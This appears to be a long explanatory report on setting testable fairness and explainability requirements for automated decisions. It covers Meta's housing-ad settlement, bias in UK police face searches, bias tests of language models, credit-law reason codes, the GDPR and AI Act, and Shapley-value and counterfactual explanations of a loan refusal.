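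The two sides also agreed what share of housing ads must stay within a variance of 10 percent and what share within 5 percent. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. For sex, 82.6 percent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to be within 10 percent by the end of April, 87.2 percent by the end of August and 91.7 percent by the end of December. The table shows the final targets and the results for May to August 2024, taken from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance.

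| Characteristic and largest variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. The Justice Department had concluded that Meta's system would substantially reduce the gaps. The odd decimals and the lower targets for race suggest that the negotiators started from what the system could achieve rather than from how large a gap would harm people looking for a home.

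A variance limit of 10 percent is lenient. In the example above, men receive 40 percent of the impressions and women 60 percent, a ratio of 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The limit protects small groups even less. If Black users make up 10 percent of the eligible audience and never see the ad, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percent, and the ad still passes. The settlement also sets no limit for the ads outside the target, so nearly a fifth of the larger ads could have a racial gap of any size.

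### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from Meta's totals for each ad and got the same percentages. It had no data on individual users for the period, so it tested Meta's method on invented data and found that the results for race were sensitive to how Meta inferred race with BISG. Meta assigned a user to a race only if BISG gave that race a probability of at least 50 percent.

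Guidehouse also looked for ways the results could be too favourable. For example, some ads had very different impression counts in the data on sex and the data on race, because Meta could not classify every user. When Guidehouse counted all of those ads as failures, the share within the 10 percent limit for race, among ads with at least 300 impressions, fell from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target. Guidehouse checked Meta's arithmetic carefully, but it ran no ads of its own and received no information on what the ads in Meta's data cost.

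In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) identify three weaknesses in Meta's settlement. First, it counts impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. Second, a small ad counts as much as a large one, so Meta could meet the targets while leaving its biggest ads unbalanced. The researchers estimate from 32,867 political ads that leaving out the largest 19 percent would exempt 78.9 percent of impressions, assuming housing ads vary in size similarly. They do not show that Meta did this. Third, a platform can close a gap by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that sees it more, which benefits neither group.

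To test VRS itself, the researchers ran 36 pairs of ads, identical except that one ad in each pair carried the housing label that switches VRS on. The ads were for products such as shampoo, golf and university courses, because Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance exceeded 10 percent only for the ad without VRS. Part of that improvement comes from the method, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that used VRS. Those ads were therefore bound to have results close to the estimates.

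Their findings on cost don't depend on that estimate. With VRS, ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02 percent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. The researchers also tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. A threshold that covers only the gap gives a company no reason to prefer the better method. The settlement could have added a second condition, for example that the total number of people reached must not fall.

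Meta also applies VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads, where it has no legal targets to meet. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad without VRS, Black users received 60 to 65 percent of impressions. Their share was 43 to 44 percent with the housing label and 55 to 60 percent with the job or credit label. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that VRS changed who saw the ad much more where a court could enforce a target.

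The agreement expired on 27 June 2026, ending the court's oversight and Meta's duty to report every four months. Meta kept some special treatment of housing ads. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, has a copy of a Meta help page from early September that still advises advertisers on fixing rejected housing ads. The page doesn't show whether Meta still balances the audiences for those ads. Without the compliance reports, outsiders would have to run paired ads to find out.

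### Face searches by British police

British police can use face recognition software to compare a photo of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software scores how closely each face resembles the suspect's and returns those that score above a cut-off. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone not in the database wrongly returns a match. It found these rates at one of the lower cut-offs:

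| Person in the photo | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In searches for 10,000 people from each group who are not in the database, the software would wrongly return a match for 4 White people, 400 Asian people and 550 Black people. Checking race alone would have hidden the worst result, because the false match rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men.

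Police leaders had known about the problem for more than a year. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that police leaders received the laboratory's earlier findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher cut-off that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher cut-off had reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent.

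The police had a serious argument for the lower cut-off. A match is only a lead, and officers are supposed to compare the faces themselves before acting on it. A missed match could leave a violent offender free, and the higher cut-off reduced the share of searches that produced anything to follow up from 56 to 14 percent. But those figures count correct and incorrect matches together, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost. Checking by eye is also a weak protection, because the software is designed to find lookalikes. An innocent person who resembles a suspect may have to explain themselves to the police, and the lower cut-off made this far more likely for a Black woman than for a White man.

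When the council chose the cut-off that produced enough leads, it also fixed the false positive rate for each group, and so decided how much bias to accept without having to set a bias threshold. The police could instead have set the highest false positive rate they would accept for any group, such as 1 in 1,000, found the lowest cut-off that met it for every group, and then asked whether the remaining leads made the software worth using. They might still have chosen the lower cut-off, but they would have had to openly defend a false positive rate of 9.9 percent for Black women.

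A limit on each group's rate also works better here than a limit on the ratio between groups. Suppose a higher cut-off reduced the rates to 0.001 percent for White people and 0.05 percent for Black people. Black people would then have 5 false matches in 10,000 searches instead of 550, but the ratio would be 50. With rates this low, the ratio can be high even after most of the harm has gone, although a ratio of 50 would still be a good reason to look for better software.

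The Home Office had already bought replacement software when it published the tests. It said that independent testing had found settings at which the new software had no statistically significant bias, and that it planned to trial the software in early 2026. Better software can reduce false matches while losing fewer real ones than a higher cut-off would. "No statistically significant bias" is a weaker assurance than a maximum false-match rate for each group, because a test with few photos of Black women could miss a large difference.

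### Testing language models with names and questions

The same language model can screen résumés and answer medical questions, so there is no single set of decisions to check. Researchers mostly use two kinds of test. One is the name-swap test, in which they give the model the same résumé or loan application several times and change only the name. If the model treats "Emily" better than "Lakisha", the qualifications can't be the reason. Economists used this method on employers long before language models existed. But names also suggest social class, so the test can't isolate race.

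The other kind of test is a set of questions with known answers. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which covers nine characteristics such as age, race and religion. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a passage might mention that a young man and an old man were both at a computer shop, then ask which of them was bad with technology. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Other versions add a fact that settles the question, so a model can't do well simply by refusing to answer. For questions with missing information, the bias score is:

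bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers that name someone − 1)

If a model correctly answers "can't tell" to 90 of 100 questions, and 8 of its other 10 answers follow the stereotype, its score is 0.10 × (2 × 0.8 − 1), or 0.06. A score of zero means the answers don't lean either way, and a negative score means they lean against the stereotypes.

BBQ tests a model's answers, but a model might answer evenly and still make biased decisions. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, therefore had models make decisions about invented people: which job candidates to advance, which loans to approve and which patients to treat urgently. Each profile appeared under names suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The researchers also varied the instructions, for example by asking the model to reason first or to imagine a debate between an advocate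 and a sceptic. They tested three of Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 7,909 decisions.

Only one of the 34 reported combinations of model, task and instructions had an impact ratio below 0.80. In that case, Claude Sonnet chose job candidates without special instructions and advanced 64.6 percent of candidates with names suggesting Black women and 50.0 percent of those with names suggesting White men, a ratio of 0.774. The other 33 ratios ranged from 0.82 to 1.00.

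The failure depends on very few decisions. With 24 profiles, each tested twice, those rates amount to 31 and 24 approvals out of 48. If Sonnet had advanced one more White man, the ratio would have been 25 / 31, or 0.81, and every cell would have passed. Comparing the highest and lowest of six groups also makes a low ratio more likely by chance than comparing only two groups.

Morla and colleagues had made a similar mistake with the models' numerical scores in an earlier draft. They took it as evidence of bias that the spread across six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs. But six random numbers spread further than two on average. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2.53σ for six scores and 1.13σ for two. Noise alone therefore gives a ratio of 2.25, which accounts for almost all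 of the 2.4 they found.

The revised test checks whether the same groups tend to come out ahead on profile after profile. It shuffles the group labels within each profile thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data produce differences as large as the real ones. Four of the 34 cells, all in hiring, had differences that chance was unlikely to explain. Sonnet's failing cell was one of them, but the other three had impact ratios of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97 and would have passed the four-fifths test. In all four, names suggesting White men had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

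This is the reverse of what most name-swap tests look for, and the effect is small and comes from a small set of invented profiles. In another cell that narrowly missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest. These results don't show that language models generally favour or disfavour either group. The more useful finding for setting a threshold is that 0.80 missed three of the four consistent differences and caught the fourth by a single decision.

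### Choosing between 0.80 and 0.666

A larger test shows how much the choice of threshold matters. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified résumés for real job descriptions. For one model, GritLM, it compared how many White and Black men reached the top 50 in each scenario. The impact ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1.0. The share of scenarios that counted as discriminatory was 55.41 percent with a threshold of 0.80 and 20.72 percent with a threshold of 0.666.

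The model's rankings were the same in both cases. More than a third of the scenarios had ratios between the two thresholds, so someone could say the model discriminates most of the time or about a fifth of the time, depending on the threshold. Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting the whole range, from about 20 to 57 percent once sampling error is included, because nobody has shown that one threshold identifies unfairness better than the other.

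The lower number, 0.666, comes from a significance test. If 50 people from each group apply and an employer picks 20 from one and 30 from the other, the ratio of selection rates is 20/30, or about 0.666, and the gap is 2.0 standard deviations, just enough to be significant. This holds only for groups of roughly that size. If the 50 places went to people from two groups of 1,000, the same split would be only 1.4 standard deviations and would not be significant. With 1,000 places, a much smaller gap would be significant. A company that adopted 0.666 as a general standard would therefore be using it outside the setting it came from, as fairness toolkits did with 0.80.

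The wide range of ratios is a separate problem because an average can hide jobs that fall below the threshold. Suppose two models both have an average ratio of 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80. If one model's ratios run from 0.82 to 0.88, every job passes, but if the other's run from 0.50 to 1.0, many jobs fail. An employer that uses a language model for dozens of jobs needs to know the share that fall below its threshold as well as the average. Published tests seldom report that share. Of the 28 sets of results on hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they varied.

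### What developers publish and what the government buys

Developers of large language models publish some bias results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gave the model's accuracy on BBQ. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gave BBQ results and the results of a test of political even-handedness. Readers can use these results to compare one model with the next, but neither company tied them to a bias score that would have stopped the release.

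Political bias needs a different test because there is often no correct answer to compare with. In a method that Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers ask a model for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy, and another model judges whether the two responses are equally good. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94 percent of them, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89 percent for GPT-5. A three-point gap between models may mean little, since the result depends on the topics and the judging model, both of which Anthropic chose.

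A month earlier, OpenAI had taken a different approach, asking about 500 questions, many of them politically loaded, and scoring the answers for faults such as presenting an opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 94 percent because most questions people ask ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. A buyer setting a threshold for political bias would first have to specify which questions to count.

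The US government has become such a buyer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI", which told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Vendors have to supply documents such as a system card and an acceptable-use policy, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. If a vendor doesn't comply, the agency can end the contract and may charge the vendor for removing the model.

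This gives the rules a consequence, which most corporate principles lack, but sets no metric or threshold. Two officials could read the same system card and disagree about whether a model that is even-handed 94 percent of the time is neutral enough to buy. The order treats some attempts to reduce bias as bias. Its examples of ideological dogma include manipulating how a model represents race or sex and building in concepts such as unconscious bias. It also lists discrimination by race or sex, so a vendor could use a name-swap test to show that its model treats applicants alike. A vendor that retrained a model to raise one group's selection rate would be less sure of complying, even if the change brought the impact ratio above 0.80.

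## Writing an explainability requirement

A team told that "the model must be explainable" has no way to test whether it has complied. A developer might think a loan model passes because the lender has documented its formula, while a refused applicant who reads the formula still can't tell why they didn't get a loan. The word also has competing meanings. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, use "explainability" for how well people can understand why a model produced an output, and "interpretability" for how well they can understand its inner workings. They note that NIST, the American standards agency, defines the two words almost the other way round. They also expect that supervisors will often find a model explainable only "to a certain extent", and how much is enough depends on the context and on who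 is asking.

### The parts of a requirement

A testable requirement specifies who receives the explanation, what that person must be able to do with it, whether it covers one decision or the whole model, when it arrives and how the lender checks that it works. The recipient's task largely determines the rest. An applicant who wants to reapply needs a prompt explanation of one decision. An auditor looking for discrimination needs an explanation of the whole model, because a single refusal can't reveal a pattern.

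The table gives a requirement for each of four readers of the loan model. The numbers are invented.

| Reader | What they must be able to do | What the explanation covers | When it arrives | How the lender checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Spot errors in their data and see what to change before reapplying | One decision: up to four reasons, and one change that would have led to approval | With the refusal, within 30 days of a complete application | In at least 95 percent of sampled refusals, the reasons match the inputs that lowered the score most. Making the stated change and running the model again produces an approval. |
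| Loan officer | Decide whether to overrule the model | One decision: the inputs that raised and lowered the score, and any unusual values | Before the officer confirms the decision | In a trial with errors planted in past applications, officers catch at least 80 percent of them. |
| Auditor | Find out whether the model uses a banned input or a close proxy for one | The whole model: inputs, training data and results by group | Before release, and within ten working days of a request | The auditor can reproduce the scores of 200 sampled applications from the lender's records. |
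| Developer | Trace a fault to its cause | Both: the model's code and settings, and a full log of each decision | As soon as someone reports a fault | A developer who did not build the model finds a planted fault within one working day. |

Two of these checks measure what people can do with an explanation, which takes more work than confirming that a document exists. An officer may read a clear explanation and still approve whatever the model recommends. The lender can test for this by planting errors in past applications, such as an income with a missing digit, and counting how often officers notice.

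Adding detail can make an explanation worse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. The lender can choose most of the table's contents, but the law dictates part of the applicant's row.

### Reasons for refusal under US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for its decision. Telling applicants that they missed a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not specific enough. The lender can put the reasons in the refusal notice. Under the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it can instead tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for the reasons, which it must then supply within 30 days.

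The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that might puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as "not likely to be helpful". If an applicant passes the model but a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

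The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time. An applicant may therefore learn which factor mattered but not what to change.

Lenders usually keep a standard list of reasons, each with a code, and software selects the codes for each refusal. The commentary describes two acceptable ways of selecting them. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

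Suppose the loan model adds up points for four factors, and an applicant scores 500, which is 100 points below the cut-off.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at the cut-off | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 210 | 60 | 170 | 20 |
| Debt compared with income | 120 | 160 | 40 | 165 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 110 | 20 | 119 | 29 |
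| Income | 140 | 120 | None | 110 | None |
| **Total** | **500** | **600** | | **564** | |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects payment history and debt, while the second selects debt and length of credit history. The second method doesn't tell the applicant about their payment history, even though that is where they fall furthest behind people who barely qualified for a loan. If the lender gives three reasons, both methods select the same ones in a different order.

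The lender's requirement should therefore specify the comparison group and the number of reasons. Otherwise, two different sets of reasons can pass the check in the applicant's row, which requires the reasons to match the inputs that lowered the score most. Comparing applicants with people at the cut-off seems more useful to someone who plans to reapply, because it shows what separated them from an approval.

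Both methods need separate points for each factor. A model that combines hundreds of inputs in complicated ways doesn't produce those points, so the lender has to estimate how much each input contributed, and the estimate can be wrong.

### The CFPB's advice on complex models

In May 2022 the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that a lender can't use its model's opacity as an excuse for failing to identify the reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) says that lenders using AI can't rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons don't describe the real ones. For example, a lender whose model marked someone down for where they shopped couldn't tick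 "insufficient income" just because it was the closest item on the list.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, in its notice *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the notice, the agency did not dispute what the documents said and planned to review whether to reinstate any of them. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

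The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so withdrawing the circulars did not remove it. The duty is also separate from disparate impact, which the CFPB deleted from Regulation B in 2026. A lender that can't identify why its model refused an applicant still risks breaking the law, although it no longer has CFPB guidance on how the rule applies to AI.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

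Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

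Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to have a particular decision explained, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

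An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that a company had not adequately explained a woman's score, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the explanation was sufficient. She challenged that decision in a second court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert listed several items, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have to supply other scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the information.

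The Court of Justice set a different standard. The company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The model's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. If the real assessment differed from the result reported to her, the company also had to explain the difference.

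The Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The applicant who scored 500 might be told, "You would have been approved if you had owed €4,000 less and had not missed a payment in the past year." That is more useful than a notice listing "payment history" and "debt". But several changes might have raised the score to 600, and the Court did not specify how to choose among them. The lender could choose one that the applicant can't realistically make. The lender's explainability requirement should rule this out, for example by excluding changes to age and any rise in income above 10 percent.

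Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from having to give any more information. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant can see. The Court also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access when it would endanger a business or trade secret. In many cases the conflict may be smaller than companies fear, because a good explanation for an applicant doesn't need to contain the formula.

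The GDPR right is strongest when no person takes a real part in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. So a credit agency can't avoid the rule just because the lender sends the refusal. But if a loan officer makes an independent decision on the application, Article 22 does not apply.

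### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of those cases because it also applies when a person makes the decision with help from a high-risk system, a category that includes most software for assessing people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer, such as a bank, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so an applicant refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR.

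Article 13 is meant to inform the bank rather than the applicant. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. These duties are due to apply to credit-scoring systems from December 2027.

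A bank that buys its loan model needs the information its supplier provides under Article 13 to give applicants the explanation required by Article 86. If the supplier reveals only the final score, the loan officer can tell an applicant that the model played a part but not which elements of their application mattered. The bank should therefore put its explainability requirement in the purchase contract. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy for explanations.

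### Whether standards and supervisors set a number

IEEE 7001, which an international engineering association published in 2021, comes closest of any standard to rating transparency numerically. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which they helped write, in *IEEE P7001*. The draft has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For people using a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive guide. At level 3, the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?" The draft left level 5 undefined for users.

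An assessor checks whether the required feature is present. The levels describe kinds of information and don't measure its quality, so two loan websites could both offer a "why" button even if one gave much vaguer answers. The draft requires information to be honest but doesn't specify how often an explanation must be right. A system can comply by reaching level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading.

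The draft covers loan recommendation systems, but a refused applicant doesn't fit neatly into any of its five groups, because the user of a loan model is arguably the loan officer. A worked example about a hospital cleaning robot is more useful to the lender. The robot's fictional designers record the level they chose for each group and, in some cases, why a higher level is unnecessary. The lender could similarly record why it gives applicants a written counterfactual explanation but no interactive tool for testing other changes.

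TS 6254, a newer technical specification from two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025), does include the "AI subject" among its stakeholders. It classifies explanations by features such as the reader's expertise and the depth of the information. It aims to describe methods and advise on when to use them, so it is more a catalogue than a pass-or-fail test for models.

Lenders should adopt a distinction made in a March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification. The draft defines a rationale as the information on which a decision was based, and a justification as information that would be sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not it affected the system. Suppose a model refuses someone because of missed payments, but their debts alone would also have been enough. Citing the debts would be a justification but not a rationale. Under the draft, either counts as an explanation once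 it is expressed understandably. Regulation B and the Court of Justice are stricter, because they require the factors the lender actually considered and the principles it actually applied. The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is close to fidelity, and a lender can measure it, but the definition includes no minimum.

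Financial supervisors have been no more specific. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on managing models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of the documents explicitly mention explainability. More often, supervisors expect directors to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them, and independent staff to check that the models' design makes sense. Supervisors also differ on models that banks buy from other companies. The Emirati central bank considers a model unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to check it using the best information available.

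Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend stricter explainability standards for riskier uses, especially decisions that a company has to explain to customers or regulators. They do not propose a minimum score and report that there is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete. Most of the numbers in these laws and standards set deadlines or levels, or come from the CFPB's advice about four reasons. A lender that wants its stated reasons to be right 95 percent of the time therefore has to choose and defend that figure itself.

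### Interpretable models or explanations added afterwards

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using models that people can understand directly, such as scorecards and short lists of rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation added to a complex model can't match the model in every case, because if it did, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. If the explanation is wrong for one in ten applicants, an applicant can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

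Rudin also denies that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful categories such as income and payment history. One of her examples, based on the Florida records from the COMPAS dispute, is a list of three rules that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a good argument against buying COMPAS but weaker evidence about complex models in general, because COMPAS's predictions were right only about 65 percent of the time by ProPublica's counts.

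Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens (2023) compared simple and complex models on nearly 100 datasets for the *Harvard Business Review*. The simpler models were no less accurate on almost 70 percent of the datasets. This gives some support to Rudin's position, but a ban on complex models would have reduced accuracy on roughly three datasets in ten.

The case for complex models in lending rests partly on a 2015 study by Lessmann and colleagues, which compared 41 prediction methods on eight credit datasets. Several complex methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, outperformed logistic regression, the industry's traditional method. But logistic regression is only one kind of interpretable model, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Supervisors also disagree about how much complex models improve performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the European Banking Authority's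 view that these models may perform better at the expense of explainability, but also cite a report involving Canada's banking supervisor, according to which they aren't always more accurate.

Accuracy also matters to applicants. If a complex model can identify reliable borrowers who have little credit history, banning it would deny loans to people who would have repaid them. For some tasks, such as recognising faces, nobody could write a short list of rules that worked nearly as well as a complex model. Even a scorecard becomes hard to follow if it has 200 factors.

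Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise in which supervisors could ask developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", with safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to quickly stop using the model.

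The lender could apply this by deciding in advance how much extra accuracy would justify a complex model. Suppose the first loan model, which makes 430 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, is an interpretable scorecard, and a complex alternative makes 424. The difference could easily be chance, and the lender would have little reason to accept a model whose explanations are sometimes wrong. If the alternative made 330 mistakes on new applicants, the case for using it would be much stronger, because 100 more people would receive the right decision.

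For a loan model that uses ordinary financial data, it seems reasonable to start with an interpretable model and require evidence of a benefit before replacing it with a complex one. An interpretable model lets the lender check exactly how many points each factor contributed, but the lender still has to decide which of those facts the applicant needs. The scorecard in the reason-code example was fully interpretable, yet two accepted methods selected different reasons for the same refusal.

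## Testing whether explanations meet the requirement

It is easy to check that a refusal notice contains reasons, but harder to check that they are right when the lender has to estimate them from a complex model. Lenders usually do this with feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. They then have to test whether the attribution matches the model and whether it helps the person who reads it.

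### Shapley values for a refused applicant

Shapley values are the standard method of feature attribution for data such as loan applications. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players (*shapr*, 2025). Feature attribution uses them to divide a model's score among its inputs.

Suppose the lender's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from their debt and credit history. The average score is 0.50, and one refused applicant gets 0.20. We would expect a score of 0.35 if we knew only this applicant's debt, and 0.45 if we knew only their credit history. The effect of each fact on the expected score depends on which one we learn first, so the Shapley value averages over both orders.

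| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.50 to 0.35, or −0.15 | 0.35 to 0.20, or −0.15 |
| Credit history first | 0.45 to 0.20, or −0.25 | 0.50 to 0.45, or −0.05 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.20** | **−0.10** |

Together, the two values account for the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.20. The general formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

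Here d is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when we know only the inputs in S. The sum covers every such set, and the fraction gives equal weight to every order in which we could learn the inputs. A set of 20 inputs has more than a million subsets, so software such as SHAP often estimates the values from a sample.

"Knowing only the debt" can mean two things when inputs are correlated. The marginal version fills in the unknown inputs with values from applicants in general, while the conditional version uses values from applicants with similar debts. Suppose the model uses only debt, but an applicant's neighbourhood predicts their debt perfectly. The marginal version gives debt the full −0.30 and neighbourhood nothing. In the conditional version, knowing either input is enough to predict a score of 0.20, so each gets −0.15. *A Theoretical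 Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that only the conditional version can credit an input the model never uses.

The marginal version is therefore safer for a refusal notice, which has to give factors the lender actually considered. But it can test the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history, and *shapr* warns that it can mislead when inputs are strongly related. An auditor looking for proxies may learn more from the conditional version.

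The explanation also depends on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with people who barely qualified, whose average score is 0.60. They have almost as much debt as the applicant but much longer credit histories, so the score is 0.50 when only the debt is known and 0.30 when only the history is known. Debt now contributes −0.10 and credit history −0.30. The main reason for the refusal has changed to credit history, although the model and the applicant are the same. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they handle unknown inputs, so requiring "SHAP values" without further detail doesn't fully specify the calculation.

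### A counterfactual explanation of the same refusal

The lender could instead tell this applicant what change would have led to approval. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) gives raising income and reducing debt as typical examples. If the cut-off is 0.60, the lender can lower the debt on the application in steps, rerunning the model each time, until the score reaches 0.60. It might then tell the applicant, "You would have been approved with debts of €2,000 instead of €12,000."

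The lender can confirm that the statement is true of the model, but the statement may still be useless to the applicant. Someone who could easily pay off €10,000 might not need the loan. A longer credit history takes years to build, and the lender may have replaced the model by then. Changing one input can also affect another. If the applicant pays off and closes their oldest credit card, their recorded credit history may get shorter, and the lender could refuse them again. A better test would change every input that the advice is likely to affect before running the model again.

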